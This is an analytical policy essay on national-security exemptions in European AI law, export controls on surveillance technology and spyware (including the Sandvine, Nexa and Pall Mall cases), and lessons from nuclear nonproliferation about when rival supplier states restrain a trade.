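| Defence | The same exemption applies | Defence is outside the convention altogether |
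| Contractors | Exempt when they do exempt work | Governments can exempt national-security work that contractors do for them |
| Foreign police | Exempt when they use AI under a cooperation agreement and provide adequate safeguards | No separate clause |

The EU's national security exemption covers only systems used exclusively for that purpose. If police use a face recognition system to look for burglars and an intelligence service uses the same system to look for spies, the AI Act still applies. Under the Act, police may identify people in public in real time only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing child or preventing an attack. An intelligence service can avoid these limits by running its own copy of the software for national security alone.

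The Council of Europe's exemption covers more activities but comes with a condition. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that governments may still use national security to avoid their human rights obligations. The condition also does little to restrain a country that has accepted few such obligations, because it refers only to law that already applies.

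### Limits of competence or a common wish

One innocent explanation for these exemptions is that they only restate an existing limit, since neither organisation has authority over its members' security. The EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member country, and the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from its remit.

That is a convincing reason for the Council of Europe's convention to exempt defence, but not national security. The Council of Europe's court, the European Court of Human Rights, regularly rules on the conduct of intelligence services, as it did in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. Opinio Juris argues that a blanket exemption departs from the court's more cautious way of balancing security against rights. The organisation could have applied the new convention to intelligence agencies, but its members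 chose not to require this.

People in those member countries can still complain to the court, so the exemption removes the new duties on AI but leaves their older rights to privacy and free expression in place. ECNL (2023), a group that works on civil society law, pointed out during the negotiations that this would not help people elsewhere. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico took part in the talks but are not bound by the European human rights convention.

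The negotiations also suggest that competence was not the only reason for the convention's security exemption. Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) records that civil society groups asked negotiators in September 2023 to leave out references to national security. Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain sought to limit the convention's scope, and that the text acquired a broad exemption for security. Much of that dispute was about private companies, so it doesn't prove that these five governments were the ones who insisted on protecting their intelligence agencies. Other governments may also have accepted a weaker text to gain more signatures. According to the European Commission (2025), the EU, Israel, Britain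 and the United States signed the convention when it opened for signature on 5 September 2024.

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the convention's exemptions for national security and most private activity to limit its effectiveness. The paper also finds that restricted participation in the talks weakened the convention's democratic legitimacy. Negotiators can keep an exemption more easily when its critics are absent from the talks.

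In the EU, member governments pushed for the wider exemption. The European Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only systems for exclusively military purposes. The governments added defence and national security in their common position of December 2022. The European Parliament's 2023 position did not include a national-security exemption, but the final law did.

The governments could reply that they were only protecting their responsibility for national security, which the EU treaties already gave them. That can explain why the AI Act exempts intelligence agencies, but it explains the exemption for private contractors less well. In a 2020 case brought by Privacy International, the EU's highest court ruled that a national-security purpose does not by itself put a measure outside EU law. If a government orders phone companies to hand over customers' data, EU privacy rules apply to the companies.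 It is harder to use the same reasoning to bring contractors under the AI Act, because its exemption applies whatever type of organisation does the work.

Governments may have wanted these exemptions to protect their methods rather than to hide abuses, since an agency that has to register its software or explain how it works could tip off the people it is trying to catch. That is a reason to make oversight secret, perhaps by giving it to a judge or a committee with security clearance, but neither text requires such oversight of exempt AI.

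The Act's clause on foreign police is even harder to explain by limits on the EU's legal powers, because the EU does regulate foreign organisations when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. It chose to exempt foreign police and judicial authorities that use AI under cooperation agreements. The Act's preamble attributes this to existing arrangements with partners who exchange information and evidence, and to the need for more such cooperation. The partners must provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights, but they don't have to follow the rules the EU sets for its own police.

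## Export controls on surveillance technology

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates systems used inside the Union, so export control law applies instead when a European company sells surveillance software to a foreign police force. Governments developed that law largely to keep weapons and nuclear equipment from their enemies. When it covers surveillance technology, officials may have to block a sale that benefits their own country to protect people in another.

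### From listing to licence to enforcement

An export control begins with a description of what needs a licence. Officials can describe a product, a harmful use or a buyer.

| Basis of the control | Example | When an exporter needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The Wassenaar Arrangement's entries on spyware and network surveillance | The product fits the technical description |
| Use | Article 5 of EU Regulation 2021/821 | The authorities decide that an unlisted surveillance product may serve repression |
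| Buyer | The US Entity List | A listed organisation would receive American goods, software or technology |

The exporter tells its government what it wants to sell and who will use it. Officials weigh the risks and approve or refuse the sale. Customs officers and auditors then look for companies that have broken the rules, and the state can fine or prosecute them.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 governments that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In 2013 it added entries on intrusion software, which includes spyware, and on network surveillance systems. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) traces the change to revelations about European surveillance technology in North Africa and to a campaign by privacy and human rights groups, including Human Rights Watch.

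The Wassenaar Arrangement isn't legally binding, and each government decides whether and how to enforce the arrangement's entries on surveillance technology. The entries also leave gaps. The one on network surveillance covers equipment that extracts and indexes large amounts of internet traffic so that an operator can search it for a particular person. It doesn't cover a filter that only blocks websites, even if a censor uses the filter on a whole country.

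The EU tried to fill such gaps with Regulation 2021/821, which took effect in September 2021. Article 5 is a catch-all control that covers unlisted goods when the exporter knows or is told of a harmful end use. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines give face recognition, emotion recognition and video surveillance as examples of unlisted technology that may call for vigilance, so much of a safe city system needs a licence only if Article 5 applies.

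### What an exporter has to know

Article 5 covers surveillance products that are or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities have told it of such a use. If the exporter learns of such a use through its own checks, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

The guidelines ask exporters to look for warning signs but don't oblige them to. As Human Rights Watch points out, reporting a risk is against the exporter's own interest. Suppose a sale would bring a profit of π, and a proper investigation has a chance q of finding something that stops it. An exporter that cares only about money will investigate if

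pc > qπ

where p is the chance of a penalty for failing to look and c is the size of that penalty. With invented figures, a company that stands to make $2 million and has a 30% chance of finding a problem expects to lose $600,000 by looking. If the authorities catch one careless exporter in twenty, the penalty must exceed $12 million. If the law punishes only companies that actually knew, c is zero for those that never looked, and ignorance is the cheapest policy.

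Germany's export office has tried to prevent this. In its leaflet on Article 5, it warns that deliberately looking away may amount to awareness and that "passivity does not protect", but this is the advice of one national authority.

Companies can also avoid the controls by selling products that fall outside the definition of a surveillance product, which covers only items "specially designed" for covert surveillance. Sweden's export authority told Human Rights Watch that phone extraction tools may not meet this definition. That reading is defensible because people usually know when an officer has taken their phone, but the officer can still copy their messages and passwords. Trade data show that the Swedish company MSAB has exported these tools to India every year since 2023. Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that Indian authorities had used MSAB's products against critics.

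### European licences and refusals

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) has the latest EU figures, which cover 2024. Member states received 320 applications to export surveillance technology to 71 destinations. Of the applications, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems, 46 for communications monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software.

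| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences granted | 330 | 293 |
| Applications refused | 20 | 13 |
| Refusals as a share of these decisions | 5.7% | 4.2% |

The numbers are too small to show that licensing has become more lenient. For other dual-use goods, EU governments reported 487 refusals in 2024 and granted 18,549 individual licences, a refusal rate of roughly 2.6%. Officials therefore seem somewhat stricter about surveillance technology than about machine tools or chemicals. The rates leave out sales that companies abandoned because they expected a refusal.

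Judging whether officials refuse the right sales requires knowing which technology went where. The regulation requires an annual public report on the products and destinations concerned, but in its guidelines the Commission tells governments to list the two separately. A reader can learn that someone applied to export interception systems and that someone applied to export to Rwanda, but not whether it was the same application.

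The Commission told Human Rights Watch that fuller figures might identify the companies exporting these products because there were so few of them. It adds in its guidelines that the details could help competitors undercut a country that had refused a sale. The first concern is plausible when the whole EU receives 18 applications for intrusion software in a year. But the regulation does not require company or product names, and its drafters wanted journalists and campaigners to be able to check the trade.

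Human Rights Watch asked all 27 EU member states for their data on surveillance technology exports. Seven supplied it, and several others said they had reported no such exports. Twelve requests failed, including those to France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters.

The partial data include some surprising approvals. Poland licensed interception systems for Rwanda in 2023, and its ministry said it had found no risk of misuse. According to Human Rights Watch, Rwanda's authorities have used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. Polish officials may have had reassuring information about the end user, but they didn't publish it.

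Bulgaria licensed surveillance exports to Azerbaijan and many other countries. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) draws on records of licences for Circles, an NSO Group affiliate, between 2018 and 2023. Circles' approved destinations included Bahrain, Mexico, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. The products included software that could probably intercept calls remotely by exploiting weaknesses in the international telephone network. The records don't show whether Circles delivered it. Bulgaria's economy minister claims "zero tolerance for abuses", and the European Commission says member states are "solely responsible" for licensing decisions.

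Enforcement is equally hard to assess. The European Commission counted 415 full-time staff administering controls on all dual-use goods in 2024, along with 1,353 audits, 270 infringements and 144 penalties. It doesn't say how many of the infringements or penalties involved surveillance technology, so nobody outside government can estimate an exporter's risk of being punished for selling it illegally. The regulation required the Commission to start evaluating the rules by September 2026.

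### French sales to Egypt

In 2013 researchers found evidence that Egypt and other countries were using FinFisher, spyware from Gamma International. The company denied that the software the researchers found was FinFisher. Middle East Monitor's *Charges dropped against French company that sold spyware to Egypt* (2022) cites an investigation by the French website Disclose. It found that three French companies, Dassault, Thales and Nexa Technologies, had sold the Egyptian authorities a mass surveillance system that included Nexa's Cerebro software.

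In 2021, four Nexa executives were charged in Paris with complicity in torture. A court later dismissed the charges relating to Egypt. In May 2026, Human Rights Watch described proceedings over Egypt and Libya as ongoing, so the dismissal may not have ended the whole investigation.

Nexa Technologies says that the sale went through French export control and "was not denied". It also says that its product did not reveal the content of communications or precise locations. The company describes a system that recorded which internet address connected to which server, though even those records can be revealing.

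Nexa lists the export approval among the reasons the court dropped the case. Whether or not the judges gave the approval much weight, the argument shows a danger of weak licensing. A company that would otherwise have to defend its choice of customer by itself can say that the state checked the customer and raised no objection, while the officials who approved the sale rarely have to explain themselves in public.

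France had reasons to want a capable Egyptian security service. Egypt buys French fighter jets, and its government was fighting an affiliate of Islamic State in Sinai. A French official could in good faith have approved interception equipment for that fight. But an export licence gives France little control over whose traffic Egypt examines once the equipment is running.

Nexa says that its Egyptian customer replaced the system around 2019 and that Nexa stopped operating in 2022. According to *Shadows of control*, the executives behind Nexa acquired Datafusion, the Emirati company that supplied monitoring centres to Pakistan. French officials have little control over what an Emirati company exports from its own country. In *How European Surveillance Technology Facilitates Repression in Egypt and MENA*, Halim (2026) concludes that weak EU controls leave the trade across the region "largely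 unchecked".

### Controls against a rival

Governments control exports much more tightly when they see the buyer as a threat. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

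The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An operator can't stay below it by spreading the work over several linked data centres. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the original sale. It covers American chips inside foreign equipment, however small their share of the equipment's value. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

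Like Article 5, the American rule depends on what the exporter knows. But US export law defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and authorities can infer this awareness if a company deliberately avoided the facts. The EU leaves this point largely to guidance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, gives national security as the purpose of its new rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau doesn't mention people who might be watched using Chinese technology. The rule may slow Chinese companies that build large language models to read intercepted messages. It will probably have less effect on face recognition, which needs far less computing power.

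Export controls aimed at rival states have powerful supporters inside government. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the new rule, and Morrison Foerster notes predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress. Before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that it could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. Under the rule, American chipmakers lose sales and data centre operators abroad lose Chinese customers. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

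Supporters of export controls on surveillance technology are mostly campaigners and members of the European Parliament. Exporters bear much of the cost, and their governments may lose some goodwill abroad. The controls mainly benefit people in countries such as Rwanda or Egypt, who can't vote in European elections and often don't know that anyone has applied for an export licence.

Export controls can be weak even when they have powerful supporters. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule. Quartz (2026) describes questions about whether Chinese companies then bought advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licences. The Bureau of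 Industry and Security (2026) responded in May 2026 with guidance that companies headquartered in China needed licences wherever they operated.

Washington also deliberately loosened some of the controls. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) reports that from January 2026 officials would consider some chip sales to China case by case, instead of presuming that they should refuse. Nvidia's H200 was among the eligible chips. The industry therefore influences both kinds of control, but a large part of the government resists that influence only on rivalry controls.

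Comparing an American rule with a European one may exaggerate the difference, since one federal bureau can act faster than 27 national authorities. The EU's controls on exports to Russia are a fairer comparison. In 2024, the EU adopted three packages of sanctions that tightened these controls, drawing on battlefield information about the technology Russia was using. It also worked with a coalition of 39 members that had adopted similar controls. For surveillance technology, the same governments produced guidelines and 13 refusals. A war in Europe is a far greater emergency, but the sanctions show that the EU can act quickly on exports when its members feel threatened.

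### The US Entity List

American suppliers generally need a licence to send goods, software or technology to an organisation on the Entity List, and the authorities often review applications with a presumption of refusal. The listed company can still sell its own products. A listing works by cutting the company off from American components and by making banks and customers wary of dealing with it.

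The United States added the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua to its Entity List in 2019 over the repression of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. It added the spyware companies NSO Group in 2021 and Intellexa in 2023. Its motives were mixed, since Hikvision and Dahua come from a rival state and customers of both spyware companies had targeted American officials. In 2024 the United States also imposed sanctions on Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, who had co-founded the surveillance company Circles. An Athens court convicted him in February 2026 over the use of Intellexa's spyware against journalists, politicians and others in Greece, and he has indicated that he is appealing, according to Human Rights Watch.

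The list has two obvious gaps: remote services, such as the cloud services that Amazon still sells to Hikvision and Dahua, and subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* (2025) describes a September 2025 rule that extended the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed organisations. That November, the United States suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension applied to surveillance companies as well as military suppliers, so the United States traded a measure that could have protected Uyghurs for economic concessions.

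The listing of Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, is harder to explain by rivalry. The Commerce Department listed it in February 2024 because Egypt had used its technology for mass web monitoring and censorship. The United States was penalising an ally's company for a sale to a long-standing partner of its own. The listing shows that a government will sometimes impose the kind of outside penalty that the transfer game requires.

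### Pakistan after Sandvine

Pakistan's telecommunications regulator issued its first tender for a national web monitoring system in 2018. The regulator wanted the system to search the internet for keywords and block "immoral" content. According to *Shadows of control*, the technology wasn't good enough for that yet, but the system could block websites. Sandvine supplied the equipment.

Amnesty International dates Sandvine's withdrawal from Pakistan to 2023. Some accounts attribute it to American sanctions, but the United States didn't add the company to its Entity List until February 2024, so the listing can't have caused an exit in 2023. Fear of a listing may have contributed, as may the bad publicity after Coda Story, a news site, revealed the Pakistani contract in 2019. The withdrawal is therefore only an indirect test of the Entity List.

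Geedge Networks, whose gateway can filter a whole country's traffic, then took over. JURIST's *Investigation ties foreign companies to Pakistan mass surveillance system* (2025) reports that the new firewall includes servers that Sandvine had sold. The New Arab instead mentions servers from a Chinese state IT company. Both accounts may be correct, because a national firewall needs many machines. If Geedge did reuse the old servers, Sandvine's sales made the new firewall cheaper and quicker to build.

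Sandvine could withdraw its engineers and software updates from Pakistan more easily than its hardware. Export controls on updates, support and licence keys may therefore achieve more than controls on new equipment. A supplier that used a licence manager like Geedge's could switch off its surveillance systems after evidence of abuse, if its contract or government required this.

Other Western companies, including Niagara Networks and Utimaco, stayed involved. The German government refused to answer questions in parliament about export licences for Utimaco and Datafusion. The Tribune's *Pakistan's mass surveillance, censorship backed by China, US, EU, UAE tech firms* reports that the German and Canadian export authorities acknowledged Amnesty's letters but didn't answer its questions, so it is unclear whether Canada reviewed the sale of Pakistan's first firewall.

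### What controls achieve when another supplier steps in

Supplier substitution, in which a second seller replaces one that has left or been barred, reduces the benefit of a control without necessarily removing it. Suppose the original system would do one unit of harm a year for T years. The replacement arrives after d years and does r units of harm a year. The harm avoided is

d + (1 − r)(T − d)

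If an export control forces out a supplier and a replacement arrives one year later, the effect over ten years depends on how harmful the replacement is. If it does 90% as much harm per year, residents suffer 19% less harm in total than if the first supplier had stayed. If it does 120% as much, they suffer 8% more. The control reduces total harm only if the replacement is less than about 11% more harmful per year than the first supplier.

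Pakistan's case could fall on either side of that line. JURIST describes Geedge's new firewall as able to block millions of internet sessions at once, and the first system had failed at one of its main tasks. But Sandvine would probably have improved its product too, so the proper comparison is with the firewall Sandvine would have been selling by then, which nobody can observe. There also seems to have been little delay, particularly if the old servers stayed in use.

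Replacing Sandvine must have cost Pakistan something, but no study has measured how much. The money the government diverted to the firewall is not a reliable measure, because part of it would have paid for upgrades anyway. There is also no good evidence about how export controls affect quality. Hikvision and Dahua lost their American AI partners in 2019, but Beraja and colleagues' data on surveillance deals end in 2021, too early to show much effect on exports. Higher costs should matter most to poor governments, unless a supplier state offers them a loan or a gift.

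A refusal may be right even if it saves nobody from surveillance. On one view, a company that helps the police tap a journalist's phone wrongs that journalist, even if a competitor would have done the same. Someone who judges actions only by their results will disagree, and may even prefer a Canadian supplier that answers Amnesty's letters to a Chinese one that doesn't. That preference makes sense only if the Canadian supplier would actually limit what its customer does, and Sandvine's years in Pakistan offer little evidence of this.

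The clearest benefit of controls is their effect on companies that depend on the countries imposing them. The Commerce Department added Sandvine to the Entity List in February 2024 and removed it that October, after the company had changed ownership and begun to withdraw from dozens of countries it considered undemocratic. The timing suggests that the listing mattered, although the new owners may have wanted to abandon a damaging business anyway. Of the 20 companies that Amnesty later contacted about Pakistan, only Niagara and AppLogic Networks, as Sandvine is now called, responded in full.

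A listing gave Sandvine a strong reason to change because it needed American technology and wanted customers in democracies. Under the penalty condition described earlier, punishment was both likely and severe. Geedge has much less to lose, since its known foreign customers are governments that want censorship and its home government is also a customer. A Western government could still try to cut off Geedge's supply of foreign components, but the company might manage without them.

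## When rival states restrain supply

An American listing could not have stopped Geedge from replacing Sandvine in Pakistan. Stopping it would have required China's agreement, and rivals do sometimes agree to withhold a technology. *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Gibbons 2021) recounts how, in the late 1970s, the Soviet Union detected preparations for a nuclear test at Vastrap, in the South African desert, and alerted the United States, which pressed South Africa to call it off. The Soviet Union and the United States were Cold War enemies, but neither wanted South Africa to have nuclear weapons.

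### Why the superpowers colluded

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. Some scholars see it as a grand bargain, in which most states gave up the bomb in return for help with nuclear energy and a promise of eventual disarmament. Others see it as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines the two views in a game-theoretic model.

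In the model, most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers and will abstain if they expect others to abstain too. A few want the bomb regardless, and the superpowers have to coerce them. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 states could build a bomb and 27 would abstain as long as their neighbours did, so the superpowers have to coerce only three. If they let those three go ahead, some of the 27 will change their minds, and there will soon be more states seeking the bomb than the superpowers are willing to coerce.

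Neither superpower could do this alone. If Washington had cut off an ally over its nuclear programme and Moscow had then offered that ally protection, Washington would have lost the ally without stopping the programme. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement "collusion" because the superpowers reached it privately, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated to other states' disadvantage.

Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting certain client states have nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that both came to oppose the spread of these weapons because of trouble with newly nuclear allies, with France causing friction within NATO and China quarrelling with Moscow. If they are right, governments can come to regret supplying a technology once they see the results.

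They tested the theory using data on how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join the treaty or comply with it. They report that the data support their predictions, and conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation. Even the historian Leopoldo Nuti, the most critical of four reviewers in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), accepts that they offer abundant evidence of the collusion itself.

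The effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is harder to establish. Dozens of states have the money and skill to build a bomb but only nine have one, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Some of the others may never have wanted one. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that researchers can't tell from the data whether a country joined because it had no nuclear plans or dropped its plans because of the treaty. Nuclear programmes are also secret, and few have succeeded, so small changes in the data can alter the results.

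Nuti disputes the explanation. He thinks the superpowers colluded mainly because the Soviet Union could now strike the United States, which made avoiding war more important to Washington than sharing nuclear weapons with its allies. Moscow's chief worry was West Germany rather than China. Nuti cites research by Balazs Szalontai in which a Soviet diplomat says the treaty was directed against West Germany and an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. Moscow didn't criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China.

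In both accounts the superpowers acted out of fear for themselves, so which one is right matters little for control technology. The Indian case suggests that they would have enforced the rules selectively even under the best conditions.

A more serious difficulty is that the model assumes two superpowers. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, asks whether China will want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. *A Subtle Call to Greatness*, a study of the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995, argues that restraint worked better with one superpower than with two, because countries that refused to join the treaty could evade pressure during the Cold War, and the United States pursued a stronger policy once it was the only superpower.

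Cooperation has since declined. According to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, Russia helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and supported sanctions on North Korea. The United States abandoned the Iran deal in 2018. After invading Ukraine, Russia came to rely on weapons from Iran and North Korea, and it now opposes pressure on them. Suppliers of surveillance technology may also be reluctant to cooperate on restraint when they need something from their customers. China and Israel both seek diplomatic support from governments that receive their surveillance technology.

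### How buyers play suppliers off against each other

Most countries that want nuclear weapons need foreign materials and technology to build them. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) explains the spread of nuclear weapons by competition among the suppliers. More than thirty states have sought nuclear weapons and ten have acquired them, including South Africa, which gave them up.

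When many suppliers compete, a buyer can tell each one that a rival has offered better terms. A supplier that insists on inspections or withholds a sensitive part then risks losing the order. Gheorghe argues that the free nuclear market of the 1950s played a key role in India's nuclear programme. The great powers try to limit nuclear transfers, and they can form a cartel more easily when they are few and their rivalry is mild. Gheorghe's book *Market of Doom* develops the argument.

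Governments buying surveillance technology are in a similar position, for example when a European official drops safeguards for fear of losing a country to China. Under Gheorghe's theory, a cartel looks unlikely at present because the leading powers are intense rivals. A cartel would also need China to help police a market in which it is the largest exporter.

### Spyware, cameras and language models

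Together, the two theories suggest that suppliers will restrain the supply of a technology when there are few of them, its spread harms them, and they can see each other's transfers. None of the three technologies in the table meets all of these conditions.

| | Spyware | Police cameras | General-purpose language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | No: companies or their infrastructure in at least nine countries | No: firms in 36 countries export surveillance AI | Only for the most capable models |
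| Harm to supplier states | Yes: customers have targeted their officials | Little | Yes from cyberattacks, little from surveillance |
| Visible transfers | Rarely | Usually | Only when customers use the developer's own service |

Camera sales are the easiest to monitor, since a city can't hide thousands of cameras and often announces the contract, but supplier states have little reason to object to them. They do have reason to object to spyware sales, but these are hard to trace. Spyware crosses borders as a download, and outsiders usually learn of a customer only when someone examines an infected phone.

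Whether anyone can monitor the use of a language model depends on whose computers it runs on. A company that runs a model on its own computers can see what its customers ask for, as Anthropic did in Mali. Once a developer has released a model for download, nobody can see who is running it. A ministry running a language model on its own servers looks like any other ministry, so other states can't spot it from a distance as the Soviet Union could spot a nuclear test site.

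### A ban that costs the supplier little

Governments sometimes restrict goods that harm only people elsewhere. Since 2006 the European Union has banned trade in equipment with no practical use except execution or torture, such as gallows, electric chairs and belts that give the wearer electric shocks. The current law, Regulation 2019/125, also requires licences for drugs suitable for lethal injection and for goods that police could use either legitimately or for torture, including some electric shock weapons.

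European governments aren't harmed when a foreign prison tortures someone, so neither nuclear theory explains this law. A better explanation is that they give up little by following it. The trade is probably small, and refusing to sell an electric chair is unlikely to lose Europe an ally or a source of intelligence. Officials can also recognise an electric chair without predicting what the buyer will do with it.

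Control technology differs on both counts, because surveillance contracts can be large and a camera that follows a dissident can also find a missing child. A few functions may be closer to the electric chair, such as software meant to identify Uyghurs by their faces, which has hardly any use that a European government would defend. Banning exports of such functions outright would be easier to administer than licensing them according to the buyer's intentions, although a buyer could still train ordinary recognition software to do the same job.

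Extending the restraint to other suppliers has been much harder. In 2017 the EU, Argentina and Mongolia launched the Alliance for Torture-Free Trade to promote controls worldwide. In 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 81 to 20, with 44 abstentions, to study common standards, so fewer than half of its 193 members supported even a study. Government experts reported in 2022, and in 2023 Alice Jill Edwards, the UN special rapporteur on torture, called for a binding treaty.

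When European export controls cut off their supply of execution drugs, American states turned to other drugs and to domestic pharmacies that mix drugs to order. The controls made executions harder to arrange but did not end them.

### The Pall Mall code

Spyware ought to be a better candidate for joint restraint, because it also threatens the governments that license it. Freedom House's *How Pall Mall Process Can Help Combat Commercial Spyware Abuse* lists members of the European Parliament, British officials and American diplomats among the people whom spyware users have targeted. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to address this trade, along with the trade in software flaws and the hiring of hackers. About 100 countries have bought such tools, according to a British intelligence estimate cited by Panagiotopoulos (2026) in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*

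*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) is voluntary. It names government officials as likely targets alongside journalists and human rights defenders. States that support it agree to weigh the risk of repression when they license exports, limit each licence to a specific end user, and have an independent body review their own use of spyware. The wording is loose, and 17 of the code's 47 practices ask governments only to explore a step, such as excluding irresponsible sellers from public contracts.

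The code also does not create a supplier cartel. It says export controls should not "impose undue market restrictions to States", and it does not prohibit governments from buying high-risk spyware, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026) is meant to help supporters apply the code's licensing provisions.

The code had 21 supporters when it launched in April 2025, based on the countries SecurityBrief Asia reported, and it now has 27. They include the United States and Italy, as well as Poland, Hungary and Greece, where serious abuses have occurred. Spain had not joined by July 2026, and neither had Israel or India, which are home to important spyware companies. Alexandra Paulus, a security researcher in Berlin, told Panagiotopoulos that earlier cyber diplomacy had gathered many states and achieved little, whereas this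 process deliberately began with a small like-minded group. Starting small may be the quickest way to write a code, but if Gheorghe is right about markets, the suppliers outside the group matter most, because they can take the orders that members refuse.

In November 2026 the Pall Mall Process produced guidelines for companies. Under these, firms should vet customers, build in safeguards, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse, but there are no penalties. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 14 of the 43 countries at the conference endorsed the guidelines, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan, so at least 13 of the code's 27 supporters did not. Campaigners had asked for mandatory "kill switches" that would let a company disable a customer's spyware, but the guidelines don't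 require them, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026).

A Ukrainian study, cited in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), found little evidence of changed behaviour in any country that supports the code. It also found spyware companies or their infrastructure in seven of those countries, though the code doesn't forbid this. Data on refused licences and cancelled contracts would be better evidence, but nobody collects it. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told Starks that countries are taking national measures without any clear way to track them. Some improvements may have gone unnoticed.

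Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* finds that the code's supporters are more likely than other countries to have strong oversight of government surveillance. This comparison has the same weakness as comparing the nuclear treaty's members with non-members, because a government whose judges already review phone hacking gives up little by supporting the code.

Some critics think the process could make matters worse. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, says it "encourages, recognizes, and anticipates further spyware use". Companies could also use their participation to repair their reputations. The Record reported that NSO Group had begun to engage with the process, although diplomats later told Panagiotopoulos that companies under sanctions would not be consulted. Some participants objected that Britain and France were restricting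 other states' access to spyware while promoting their own spyware industries.

Recorded Future expects the market to split, with some companies serving the code's supporters and others serving governments likely to abuse the tools. One participant told The Record that the United States might welcome a clear division because it would show where to apply countermeasures. A split would also leave the governments most likely to abuse the tools with sellers that have nothing to lose in the United States or Britain. An analysis in Lawfare also questions whether governments can reform the open market without driving it underground.

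### Where rivals fear the same accident

Rivals have more reason to cooperate on keeping AI systems under human control, because a failure in one country could harm the others. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give a nuclear precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. A Soviet accident could have started a war with America, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. A method that stopped an AI system from copying or improving itself without approval might be worth sharing for the same reason.

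Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in such work. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They conclude that research on verification (ways to check that others are keeping an agreement) and on shared protocols may be the most suitable. Both would be useful to states that want to catch each other cheating, but the parties to a surveillance sale do not have that aim.

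A shared fear does not guarantee that the main rivals will sign an agreement. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies endorsed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, but the United States and China did not. The endorsers promised common methods for evaluating advanced models and better reporting of serious incidents. The declaration names the dangers of cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI. It doesn't mention governments using AI to watch their own people.

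### What could turn suppliers against the trade

The spread of spyware may itself create an interest in restraint. Suppose each customer government has a 2% chance in a given year of using it against a particular supplier state's officials. If n governments have the tool and decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98^n

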